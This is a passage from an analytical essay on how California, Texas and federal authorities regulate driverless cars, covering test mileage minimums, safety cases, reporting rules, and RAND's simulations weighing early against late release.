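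| Low-speed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

Truck developers may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in other states, if the roads and conditions there are comparable to California's and the developers submit the same reports as for California.

A company with a fleet can cover these distances quickly. Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 25 days. The distances are also too short to prove much about safety. At the rate in Waymo's human benchmark, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 0.19 injury crashes over 50,000 miles. A car with five times that crash rate would still have a 39% chance of finishing without one.

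California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records companies' objections to the mileage minimums. Kodiak, which makes driverless trucks, called them arbitrary and potentially wasteful. Tesla argued that a fixed mileage ignores how difficult the roads are. Knight-Swift, a conventional trucking company, thought 500,000 miles too few to compare a driverless truck with a human driver. The department replied that it had based the figure for light vehicles on data from companies that already had driverless permits, and the figure for trucks on testing in other states. It added that it wouldn't rely on mileage alone to judge whether a vehicle is safe.

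### A description of a safety case

That other evidence comes mainly from the safety case. A developer must describe its evidence in five fields: functional safety (protection against faults), safety of the intended function (protection against shortfalls in a system that works as built), AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. It must also cover 14 core safety elements, based on the work of an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, and explain why it considers any of them irrelevant.

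The California DMV's first draft of the rules, in April 2025, would have required a completed safety case that complied with standards in each field. After industry comments, the DMV instead asked for a "comprehensive description" of how the evidence supports the case. It reasoned that developers keep revising their safety cases, that no single standard covers automated driving, and that the full evidence may be technical and extensive.

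Waymo objected to the term "safety case", arguing that a true safety case contains detailed claims and proprietary evidence, while the state was asking for "core safety information documentation". The department kept the term, but Waymo's objection had merit. An official reading a description can notice that it leaves out people who cross away from crosswalks, but would have to ask for the underlying evidence to discover that a test set contains almost no such people at night. The department can request that evidence and may consult outside experts, who must sign confidentiality agreements.

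AI safety is the field that most concerns developers of learned driving models, and one of the vaguest. The department says it covers risks unique to machine learning. In the draft, the department removed the capital letters from "Artificial Intelligence" because the phrase refers to no particular standard or defined term. One company might explain how it checked that its training data include enough cyclists in the rain, while another might describe a runtime monitor and say little about its data. The requirement gives both companies a reason to document their methods but sets no standard for how good those methods have to be.

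The rules also leave "unreasonable risk" undefined, so engineers cannot test for it. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, asked for a definition because the department can demand information about incidents that pose such a risk. The department replied with a list of incidents that can prompt an investigation, including any that pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury". Its answer to Volkswagen about "unsafe driving behavior" was more useful, because it takes the phrase to mean breaking the vehicle code or a local traffic ordinance, which engineers can test for.

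Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted the state to compare automated vehicles with the safest human drivers and to use UL 4600 as a benchmark. The department encouraged developers to refer to standards such as UL 4600 but didn't require them to, and it didn't address the comparison with human drivers in its reply. Developers therefore face the same uncertainty as they do under the UN rules.

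The state restricts driverless trucks on slower roads, even if a developer has strong evidence that its trucks are safe there. The trucks may use roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and charging stations. Kodiak and Gatik argued for using the safety case to determine which roads are suitable, but the department kept the restriction because such roads often run through residential areas and school zones.

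### Retraining without a new permit

Wayve, which expects to update its learned driving model often, warned the California DMV that requiring a permit change for every software update would be impractical. The DMV agreed that ordinary software updates don't require a new application. A developer needs one, with fresh test miles and an updated safety case, when it changes the operational design domain or the system's capabilities in specified ways.

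The department said that frequent notices of updates would be burdensome and would provide no safety-relevant information about the system's growing capabilities. That is hard to accept for learned models. A company might retrain its model to handle roadworks better and unknowingly make it worse at predicting cyclists. On the department's account, the company would need no new permit, because the cars would still drive on the same streets at the same speeds. Ullrich and colleagues' objection to relying on old evidence after fine-tuning applies here too.

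The department also dropped a proposal that developers submit a revised safety case within ten working days of a material change. Companies had complained that the meaning of "material" was unclear. Developers now describe the safety case when they apply for a permit or when the department asks, so the version on file could be many updates old.

Wayve also asked for the test miles to apply to the driving system as a whole, not to each vehicle model that uses it. The department replied that it counts the combined miles of all vehicles equipped with the system. A company that supplies several carmakers therefore doesn't have to repeat the whole distance for each of them. However, a van with different brakes and sensor positions may behave differently from the car that drove most of the miles, and the safety case would need to address this.

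The department's document contradicts itself about one kind of update. It says the department removed a requirement for a new application when a change affects how police and firefighters deal with the vehicle, because the requirement could delay an update that made the driving system easier to switch off. But in its reply to Waymo, which had asked for the requirement to be removed, the department says it declined to remove it.

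After release, the department depends on reports, which companies file monthly during testing and quarterly once they have a commercial service. If an update in early July doubled how often robotaxis got stuck, the department might not see it in the quarterly figures until the end of September. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety had asked for mileage broken down by software version, which would let the department calculate a failure rate for each update. The department asks for the version when a company adds vehicles to a testing permit, but says it will otherwise use other indicators to track the software's performance.

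In 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits outright. It can now also limit a company's fleet size, speed, locations or weather conditions. Police can send a company a notice when one of its vehicles commits a moving violation. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. A bill introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026 contains the same two time limits.

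### The end of disengagement reports

California used to require companies to report all disengagements during testing, including those where the test driver was only being cautious or had a routine reason. The April 2025 draft rules would have expanded the reports. Kodiak, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox objected, and the final rules abolished the reports. The California DMV said that disengagements gave no meaningful insight into safety, because many of them were unrelated to any failure of the driving system.

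The number of disengagements can also mislead developers who try to reduce it. In a hypothetical example, a company's cars average one disengagement per 2,000 miles in the city centre and one per 20,000 in the suburbs. If they drive half their miles in each, the overall figure is one per 3,600 miles. If the company moves 90% of its driving to the suburbs, the figure becomes one per 10,500 miles. The software looks almost three times as good although nobody has changed it, and the engineers now collect less data from the streets where it performs worst.

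A company could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would lower the count but increase the risk to other road users. Zhao and colleagues had already warned of such incentives in 2019. The department didn't make this argument, and neither source names a company that chose easier routes or discouraged its drivers from intervening. There is therefore stronger evidence that the metric was poor than that it distorted anyone's development work.

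During tests with a driver, companies now report only takeovers in response to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. Each report gives the time, place and cause. For driverless tests, companies report each time a vehicle becomes immobilised and a person has to intervene.

The new definition has a gap for learned systems. Suppose a model starts to pull out in front of a cyclist because it has misjudged her speed, and the test driver brakes, but every sensor and computer is working as designed. One company might call this a software problem and report it, while another might say nothing had malfunctioned. Investigators found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise crash either. If companies interpret "malfunction" narrowly, the new reports will leave out some of the most important errors.

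Hard braking reports may reveal a few of these errors. Companies must report when a test vehicle on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph slows by 3 m/s or more while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. Waymo wanted a threshold of 8 m/s², which it said could cut reports by more than 98%. The department refused because many dangerous situations would go unreported.

Counting hard-braking events can also give companies an incentive to make their cars brake too gently. A car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) must brake at about 5.6 m/s² to stop for an obstacle 22 metres ahead, and the company would have to report that braking. If engineers capped braking at 5 m/s² to keep the count low, the car would need 24.5 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 11 mph. The reports reduce this incentive because they also include the type of object, its distance and the closing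 speed, so the department can recognise when hard braking was appropriate.

Waymo proposed that experienced companies report how their crash rates compare with those of human drivers, instead of reporting disengagements and hard braking. This would measure harm more directly, but the department rejected the proposal because it wants information sooner and because small companies can't produce statistically meaningful results. Even with no injury crashes, a company would need to drive about 800,000 miles to claim with 95% confidence that its injury crash rate was below Waymo's human benchmark. That is 16 times the minimum for a driverless test stage.

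Cost also influenced the outcome. Waymo estimated that the April 2025 draft would cost it tens of millions of dollars over two years, and Zoox estimated more than $50 million for the whole industry. Both companies had an interest in high estimates, but the department removed several of the requirements the estimates were based on. It also gave companies 120 days to begin the new test reports, so there has been little time to see whether the reports change how companies develop driving systems.

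### A declaration in Texas

Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, under a law that also stops cities from regulating them. Senate Bill 2807, which took effect in September 2025, requires companies to hold a state authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. This requirement began in 2026, after the state had written the detailed rules.

To get an authorisation, a company must declare that its vehicles can obey traffic law, comply with federal law, carry a recording device and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. The vehicles must also be registered and insured, and the company must supply a plan for first responders. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. The law requires neither a minimum test mileage nor a safety case.

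A company can make such a declaration in good faith and be wrong. Waymo presumably believed that its cars obeyed the law, but they illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. California's system does not guarantee against this either, since Waymo also held permits there. But an official who reviews a safety case can ask in advance how often the cars met a stopped school bus in testing and what they did, while a state that relies on declarations is more likely to learn of the problem from a school district.

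Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, before it needed authorisation. Nobody sat in the driver's seat, but a Tesla employee rode in the passenger seat to monitor the car. In January 2026 Tesla began carrying some passengers without an employee on board.

### Federal proposals and exemptions

On 15 January 2025, NHTSA published a proposal in the Federal Register for AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for vehicles with automated driving systems. Applicants would have needed an independent assessment of their safety case and safety management system, and would have gained a new route to exemptions from federal vehicle standards. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, so no developer went through the programme.

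Companies still need exemptions if their vehicles lack equipment that federal standards require. Many of those standards assume a human driver who uses pedals and mirrors. Zoox's robotaxi has neither a steering wheel nor pedals, and NHTSA granted it an exemption in July 2026. Federal vehicle standards do not test how well an automated system drives, so an exemption mainly decides whether the vehicle can go without certain equipment. NHTSA's planned tests of specific driving behaviours would begin to address this, and would be closer to the pass marks for automatic emergency braking than to a safety case.

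Congress could restore a duty to make a safety case. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require one from developers of automated driving systems. It would also raise the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year for each manufacturer. The higher limit would make the safety case more important, because more people would be exposed to vehicles that the ordinary standards don't cover. How much the duty would achieve depends on whether NHTSA reviews the safety cases or developers merely keep them on file.

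### Launches under strict and light rules

If light rules were the main reason for early deployment, Texas should have had driverless services well before California. The launch dates of the best-known services don't fit that pattern:

| State | Service | Driverless launch |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Waymo, Phoenix area | October 2020, open to the public |
| California | Cruise, San Francisco | June 2022, first paid rides |
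| Texas | Cruise, Austin | December 2022 |
| California | Waymo, San Francisco | August 2023, paid rides at all hours |
| Texas | Waymo, Austin | March 2025 |
| Texas | Aurora trucks, Dallas to Houston | Spring 2025 |
| Texas | Tesla, Austin | June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |
| Nevada | Zoox, Las Vegas | September 2025, free rides |
| California | Zoox, San Francisco | November 2025, free rides |

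Cruise charged for driverless rides in San Francisco six months before it launched in Austin, and Waymo did so about a year and a half before its own Austin launch. Both companies had their engineers in the Bay Area and had tested on its streets for years. San Francisco is also denser than Austin, which makes a taxi service more attractive. These advantages evidently outweighed the extra paperwork. Under Texan rules, though, both companies might have started in San Francisco even earlier.

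Arizona had light rules and the earliest service, but Phoenix also has dry weather and wide, regular streets, so Waymo might well have chosen it even if every state had the same law. Zoox opened in Nevada and California only two months apart. It had to offer free rides in both states at first because it lacked the federal exemption needed to charge for them.

Trucks are the clearest case of a rule that delayed deployment. California banned heavy automated vehicles from its roads until April 2026, so companies that wanted to run driverless trucks had to go elsewhere. The truck developer Plus told the California DMV that the economic and safety benefits were going to other states. Texas also had other attractions, including long motorways and a lot of freight, but the ban would have kept developers out of California anyway. Because the delay came from a ban, it is weak evidence about the effect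 of requiring a safety case.

Aurora's launch in Texas also shows that companies can face obstacles even in a permissive state. Aurora took two precautions that Texas hadn't asked for. It made its own safety case a condition of release, and within weeks of the first driverless deliveries, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, which was concerned about prototype parts.

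Tesla offers the closest comparison because it ran ride services in both states at the same time. In July 2025, a month after the Austin launch, it began offering rides in the Bay Area with an employee in the driver's seat. Running the Austin service there would have required a driverless testing permit from California. That requirement probably made Austin more attractive for the first launch, but Tesla also has its headquarters in Austin, and it used an employee as a safeguard there even though Texas law didn't require one. State rules may explain where Tesla started but not how soon its software was ready.

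Strict rules in one state can also affect another. When California suspended Cruise in October 2023, the company stopped its driverless cars across the country, including in Texas, which hadn't ordered it to stop.

### Crash figures from different states

An earlier launch is worth more if the vehicles are safe, but the available data don't allow a fair comparison of safety between the states, because the federal crash reports don't include mileage. California's new rules require companies to report miles as well as crashes, so it should eventually be possible to calculate each company's crash rate there. For privately owned vehicles, companies may leave out the date, time and location of system failures and immobilisations to protect the owner's privacy.

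Tesla's Austin service is especially hard to assess. In 2025 the company had the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes withheld from the public federal data as confidential business information, so readers could see that a crash had happened but not how. Even with full descriptions, a small fleet needs time to drive enough miles for useful figures. After a million miles without an injury crash, the 95% upper limit on its injury crash rate would be about three per million miles. That is below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 but more than four times Waymo's own rate of 0.67, so a fleet with no injury crashes over that distance could still be much more dangerous than Waymo's.

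## Simulations of early and late release, and public acceptance

A rule that keeps driverless cars off the road prevents them from hurting anyone, but people continue to die in crashes involving human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to count both kinds of deaths in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy that lets consumers use automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer.

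The comparison covered 500 simulated futures. Early release saved more lives in the long term in every future, and in the short term in nearly all of them. At best, waiting led to about as many deaths as early release, and at worst it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early release would save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

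RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures in detail:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Year in which they are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of American miles | 40 years | 30 years |
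| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The researchers chose these dates and rates as inputs. In the model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), Kalra and Groves explain that the model calculates the deaths that follow from the user's assumptions, and doesn't predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said this didn't influence the work.

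### Which assumptions drive the result

A simplified version of the two futures comes close to RAND's totals. Suppose that 52,000 people would die in crashes each year without automated cars, and that these cars' share of all miles rises linearly to 80% and stays there. The 52,000 figure is higher than the roughly 37,000 deaths in 2016 because RAND's example assumes that Americans will drive more.

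With late release, autonomous cars drive an average of 40% of miles over the 30 years from 2040 to 2070 and prevent 90% of the deaths on those miles. That saves 30 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 52,000 = 562,000 lives.

Early release saves 1.09 million lives in total, but few of them in the first 15 years. In that period the share climbs from zero to 30% and the safety advantage from 10% to 90%, so the cars save 52,000 × ∫₀¹⁵ 0.02t(0.1 + 0.0533t) dt = 74,000 lives. From 2035 to 2060 the share averages 55%, and the cars save 25 × 0.55 × 0.90 × 52,000 = 644,000. The last ten years, at a share of 80%, add 374,000.

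Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results, in millions of lives saved by 2070:

| Change | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 | 0.56 |
| The first cars are 10% more dangerous than human drivers, but still 90% safer by 2035 | 1.08 | 0.56 |
| Early cars become 90% safer in 2040 instead of 2035 | 1.07 | 0.56 |
| Early cars never become more than 10% safer | 0.12 | 0.56 |
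| A public backlash halves the use of early cars in every year | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Testing alone makes cars 90% safer by 2025, and they go on sale then | 1.09 | 1.12 |

The safety of the first cars has little effect on the number of lives saved, because there are so few of them. Faster learning also matters less than RAND's argument implies. Deployment makes the cars 90% safer five years sooner, but those five years account for only 24,000 of the 530,000-life difference between the two policies. Nearly all the rest comes from the late-release policy starting adoption 20 years after the other.

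The result therefore depends heavily on the length of the wait. In the simplified version, waiting up to about six years causes no additional deaths by 2070, because RAND assumes that people adopt proven cars faster. If proven cars and cars released early both took 40 years to spread, even a short wait would cause additional deaths. Early release loses its advantage if the cars stop improving or if a backlash permanently cuts their use by about half.

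### Learning without mass deployment

Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment. Learning systems improve by encountering varied roads and weather, and in 2017 the test fleets were small.

Waymo's record partly contradicts them. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark while driving about 200 million miles a year. *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Kalra's 2017 testimony to Congress, puts American driving at 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share was less than 0.01%. A developer can evidently get far beyond a 10% improvement on human drivers with a very small share of traffic. However, Waymo took a long time to do so, as its programme began at Google in 2009, and it did some of its learning with passengers on board. Its crash comparison also leaves out freeways, whereas RAND's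 simulated cars drive everywhere.

Adoption has been much slower than in RAND's early-release scenario. In the simplified version, automated cars would drive 12% of American miles by 2026. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo served 10 cities by early 2026, more than five years after its public launch. Arizona and Texas had light rules throughout, so a strict safety threshold can't explain the slow pace there. *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy* (Leonard, Mindell and Stayton, 2020) had forecast a gradual expansion, region by region, over at least a decade. If cost and local engineering limit how fast services expand, relaxing a safety rule brings the benefits forward by less than RAND's comparison implies.

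Developers can also learn from cars that people drive. In her testimony, Kalra described "shadow mode", in which the software makes driving decisions that the car doesn't carry out, and engineers compare them with what the human did. A large fleet could collect this evidence in weeks or months without exposing anyone to the software's mistakes. But Kalra noted that nobody had validated the method, that it might be expensive, and that a developer without a fleet of ordinary cars might not be able to use it. Shadow mode also can't show how other people would have reacted to the software's decisions. If the software would have pulled out at a junction where the human waited, the recording doesn't show whether the approaching driver would have slowed down.

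Experience with older safety technology gives some reason to doubt that release speeds up improvement. A paper by Scanlon observes that fundamental improvements to such technology tend to slow down after deployment. Engineers proposed airbags in the 1950s, and General Motors first sold cars with them in the early 1970s. Driving software is different because a developer can replace it in every car overnight. RAND's model accounts for this with an input for how easily owners can upgrade their cars. But an update can't add a missing sensor, so an early release could fill the roads with cars that never get much safer, the case where early release does worst.

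### Ten per cent safer than whom

A regulator that adopted RAND's 10% threshold would have trouble applying it. Proving a 10% improvement in the death rate takes about 51 billion miles of driving, by the same method that gave 11 billion for a 20% improvement. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in six weeks, but even they would need 23 years to drive 51 billion. She concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test, and that very strict standards might prevent such deployment. Before release, the regulator would have to rely on other evidence, such as a safety case, and might well approve a car slightly worse than human drivers.

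In the simplified version, approving such a car does little harm. If the first cars were 10% more dangerous and improved on schedule, they would cause about 40 extra deaths in the first 18 months and save lives after that. In her testimony, Kalra acknowledged an argument for allowing this if early deployment quickly made the cars safer. The argument depends on improvement that nobody can guarantee at approval, and the people killed early would not benefit from it.

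The average driver is also a poor comparison for many people who would switch. According to the same testimony, alcohol is involved in 29% of fatal crashes. Suppose drunk drivers account for 1% of all miles. The other 99% of miles then have 71% of the fatal crashes, so a sober driver's rate is 0.71/0.99 = 72% of the average. A car 10% safer than average has a rate that is 90% of the average, which is 25% higher than the sober driver's. If sober drivers were the first to buy these cars, deaths could initially rise, whereas a taxi service that mostly replaced drunk driving would save far more lives than expected from a 10% improvement on the average. People who demand much more than a 10% improvement may therefore be judging their own risk correctly. *Better Than Whom?*, a newsletter article, attributes much of the dispute over automated driving to this choice of benchmark.

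RAND's totals also depend on how much people drive. If cars become 10% safer per mile but people travel 11% further, because rides are cheap or they can sleep on the way, the number of deaths stays about the same. RAND's model lets the user vary this effect. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman expects cheaper travel to increase driving and prefers to count deaths per person rather than per mile.

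Koopman agrees with RAND that once automated cars are no worse than human drivers on average, they shouldn't be delayed to improve the average further. But he argues, as in his work with Widen, that a good average can't make up for breaking traffic rules or shifting risk onto one group, and he adds that the cars must also drive defensively.

In the RAND article, Kalra asks whether society should accept automated cars when they drive like teenagers or wait until they drive like professionals. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Society tolerates 18-year-old drivers because they are a small share of all drivers and most mature within a few years. A fleet with their judgement could make the roads more dangerous for a long time, and a regulator looking for specific defects might find no defect to base a recall on.

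### Early deaths and backlash

Even if autonomous cars reduced traffic deaths overall, they would still be involved in many. In the first year of the simplified early release, they would drive about 1% of all miles. With human drivers, 520 people would have died on those miles. With autonomous cars that were 10% safer, about 470 would die. The public would hear about these deaths, but nobody could identify the 50 people who had been saved.

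Kalra recognised this danger, writing in the RAND article that a major backlash after a crash "could grind the industry to a halt" and might lead to the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the right policy probably lay between releasing cars that were just better than average and waiting for near perfection, which is a more cautious position than the report's title suggests.

The harm from a backlash depends on how long it lasts. If use of the early cars stops growing in 2025, stays at 10% of miles for ten years and then rises at the old rate, early release still saves 774,000 lives by 2070, far more than late release does, as long as the cars improve on schedule. A temporary freeze like China's in 2026 would therefore not reverse RAND's result. A loss of trust that permanently halved use would reverse it, and a freeze that led investors to give up, as General Motors did with Cruise,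 might too.

Some later models let crashes or legal rules affect the market. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) treats the manufacturer, drivers and the lawmaker as players in a game where crashes worry the public and reduce the manufacturer's market share. In the model, if the law penalises automated vehicles more heavily than human-driven ones, the manufacturer spends more on care, crashes become less costly, and adoption speeds up as its market share grows. The manufacturer takes less care and ends up with a smaller share when the law favours automated vehicles.

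*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) reaches a less favourable result for strict rules. In its model, calibrated to the American car market, an innovator decides how much to invest in safety, when to launch and what price to charge. Strict liability, under which the maker pays for harm even if it wasn't careless, makes the cars safer in the long run, but it reduces early investment in safety and slows the spread of the cars. A negligence rule, under which the maker pays only if it failed to take enough care, encourages early investment without making the cars less safe in the long run.

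The two models may differ because in the first, crashes directly reduce demand. A strict rule protects the market if buyers are easily frightened, but adds a cost if they mostly look at the price. Neither paper measured how real buyers respond to robotaxi crashes. The first compares an anxious public with a calmer one by changing a number in the formula, so its result shows what could happen, not how likely it is.

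*A General Framework to Forecast the Adoption of Novel Products* (2021) simulates individual buyers who influence one another, and varies how quickly crashes and liability disputes decline. Both decline over time regardless of how many cars people buy, so this part of the model leaves out learning from deployment. *Optimal Automated Vehicle Piloting* (Dhaness, 2025) includes such learning in a method for choosing when to start a pilot. A city planner can use the method to weigh early failures against later improvement but, as with RAND's model, has to supply estimates of both.

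### What people say and what they use

Waymo drove about 100 million of its 271 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, even though surveys suggest a small market for driverless cars. In a 2026 Pew survey, 71% of adults said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission cites older American figures in which more than eight in ten drivers wouldn't let their children or other loved ones ride in one.

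These facts are compatible, because a taxi service doesn't need most people to like it. If 71% of the adults in a city of a million adults are uncomfortable, 290,000 potential customers remain. Waymo's mileage also includes trips without a passenger, and the company limits its service to certain areas, so the figure depends on supply as well as demand. Use could grow for years before the service has to persuade reluctant riders. But in RAND's futures, automated cars drive 80% of all miles, which requires nearly everyone to accept the cars.

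Permission to operate depends on the wider public, including people who never take a robotaxi but meet them at crossings and can complain to a city council. Ridership is therefore a poor measure of whether the public would tolerate a serious crash, and so is a survey of fears about riding. Researchers would learn more by asking residents which specific risks from other people's robotaxis they would accept, and comparing their answers with their responses to a local proposal to expand the service.

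### Approval in stages

In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), London and Danks, both philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, propose that a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration approve automated vehicles in stages. This would make it possible to learn from real traffic without releasing a car everywhere at once. They compare automated vehicles with new drugs because developers introduce both into complex and changing environments without fully knowing when or why they work.

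It would assess the hardware and software together with the conditions in which the developer expects them to work, a combination London and Danks call an "ensemble". A delivery truck that follows a few fixed routes from an airport belongs to a different ensemble from an identical truck that delivers to any address in the city. The second truck needs a new assessment even if its code is the same.

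In the first stage, the developer tests the truck in simulation and on closed tracks to find conditions in which it fails. For example, if the truck can't find a way around a road closure on one of the fixed routes, the developer must either improve it or restrict its use. The developer then gives the regulator the results and its model of when the truck should work.

The truck then drives on public roads under close monitoring, starting in easy conditions and moving to harder ones. The developer chooses trips that test particular predictions and records situations the model didn't cover. London and Danks consider a claim of two million miles without an accident relatively uninformative if nobody knows where the miles were driven. California's stages are similar, but the state also sets minimum mileages.

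Once the regulator agrees that the truck is ready, confirmatory testing measures its reliability in ordinary traffic. Trained engineers supervise at first and log every intervention. Approval covers only the conditions in which the truck has met the regulator's benchmarks. The regulator keeps monitoring the truck and can order changes. It can also demand all the design and test data, but it must keep trade secrets confidential.

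London and Danks argue that this would increase trust and protect careful developers from cheap, unreliable competitors whose crashes would discredit the whole industry. They accept that more testing and disclosure would probably slow some development, that developers might gain too much influence over the regulator, and that political opposition would be strong. The testing also raises an ethical problem because a cyclist who shares the road with a test truck hasn't agreed to take part, whereas patients in a drug trial can give informed consent. A regulator that can stop the test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

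The simplified version of RAND's model gives a rough estimate of about 75,000 additional deaths by 2070 if staged approval postponed the early release by two years and changed nothing else. Staged approval would offset those deaths if it prevented a backlash that permanently cut the use of the cars by 7%. Kalra also favoured gradual exposure in her testimony, with the number of vehicles growing as they met stricter safety criteria.

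*An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes a method that could shorten the stages. After each round of road tests, the method uses the results so far to choose where to drive next. It starts cautiously and allows riskier settings as its estimates improve. In a numerical example, the method made the evaluation shorter, safer and more accurate. The paper also warns that testers might stop too soon or apply a result too broadly, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to do both.

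The comparison with drugs is weakest for software updates. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may retrain a driving model every month. London and Danks want a new evaluation whenever any part of the ensemble changes. If that meant repeating the road stages for each update, the next version would be ready before the regulator had finished evaluating the last one. A workable system would need quick standard tests for routine updates and all the stages for new cities, new sensors or a new kind of driving model.

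### Whether rules have changed the pace

Claims about the effect of regulation are much more common than measurements of it. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a broad review of the field, warns that overly cautious safety rules, especially for testing, could undermine innovation. In *Autonomous Now*, a report for the Manhattan Institute (a think tank that promotes economic choice), McGillis says that policy barriers are delaying adoption. Koopman (2023) told Congress that existing rules did not meaningfully limit development of the technology, and that it could take 5 to 25 years to mature.

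Each side can point to suggestive cases. California's ban on heavy automated vehicles kept driverless trucks off its roads. But the 2023 review lists Delaware and Indiana as having no rules on automated vehicles, and none of the best-known driverless services launched there first. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) uses laws, official guidance and interviews to compare procedures in ten states, but doesn't estimate how fast the same companies would have moved under other rules.

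None of these works isolates a causal effect of regulation on investment, testing or deployment. This effect is hard to measure because companies choose where to operate for many reasons, and states often tighten their rules because companies are already active or have had crashes. A simple comparison of states could therefore make strict rules appear to attract developers or cause crashes.

California's new rules of April 2026 could provide better evidence of how regulation affects deployment. Suppose that driverless miles grow by 30% in California in the following year and by 50% in Arizona. The 20-point difference would measure the effect of the rules if miles would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both states, which researchers could partly check against earlier years. Texas would be a poor comparison because it began requiring its own state authorisation in the same year. Arizona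 is also an imperfect comparison, because Waymo operates in both states and its fleet is so large that sending more cars to one of them could outweigh any effect of the rules.
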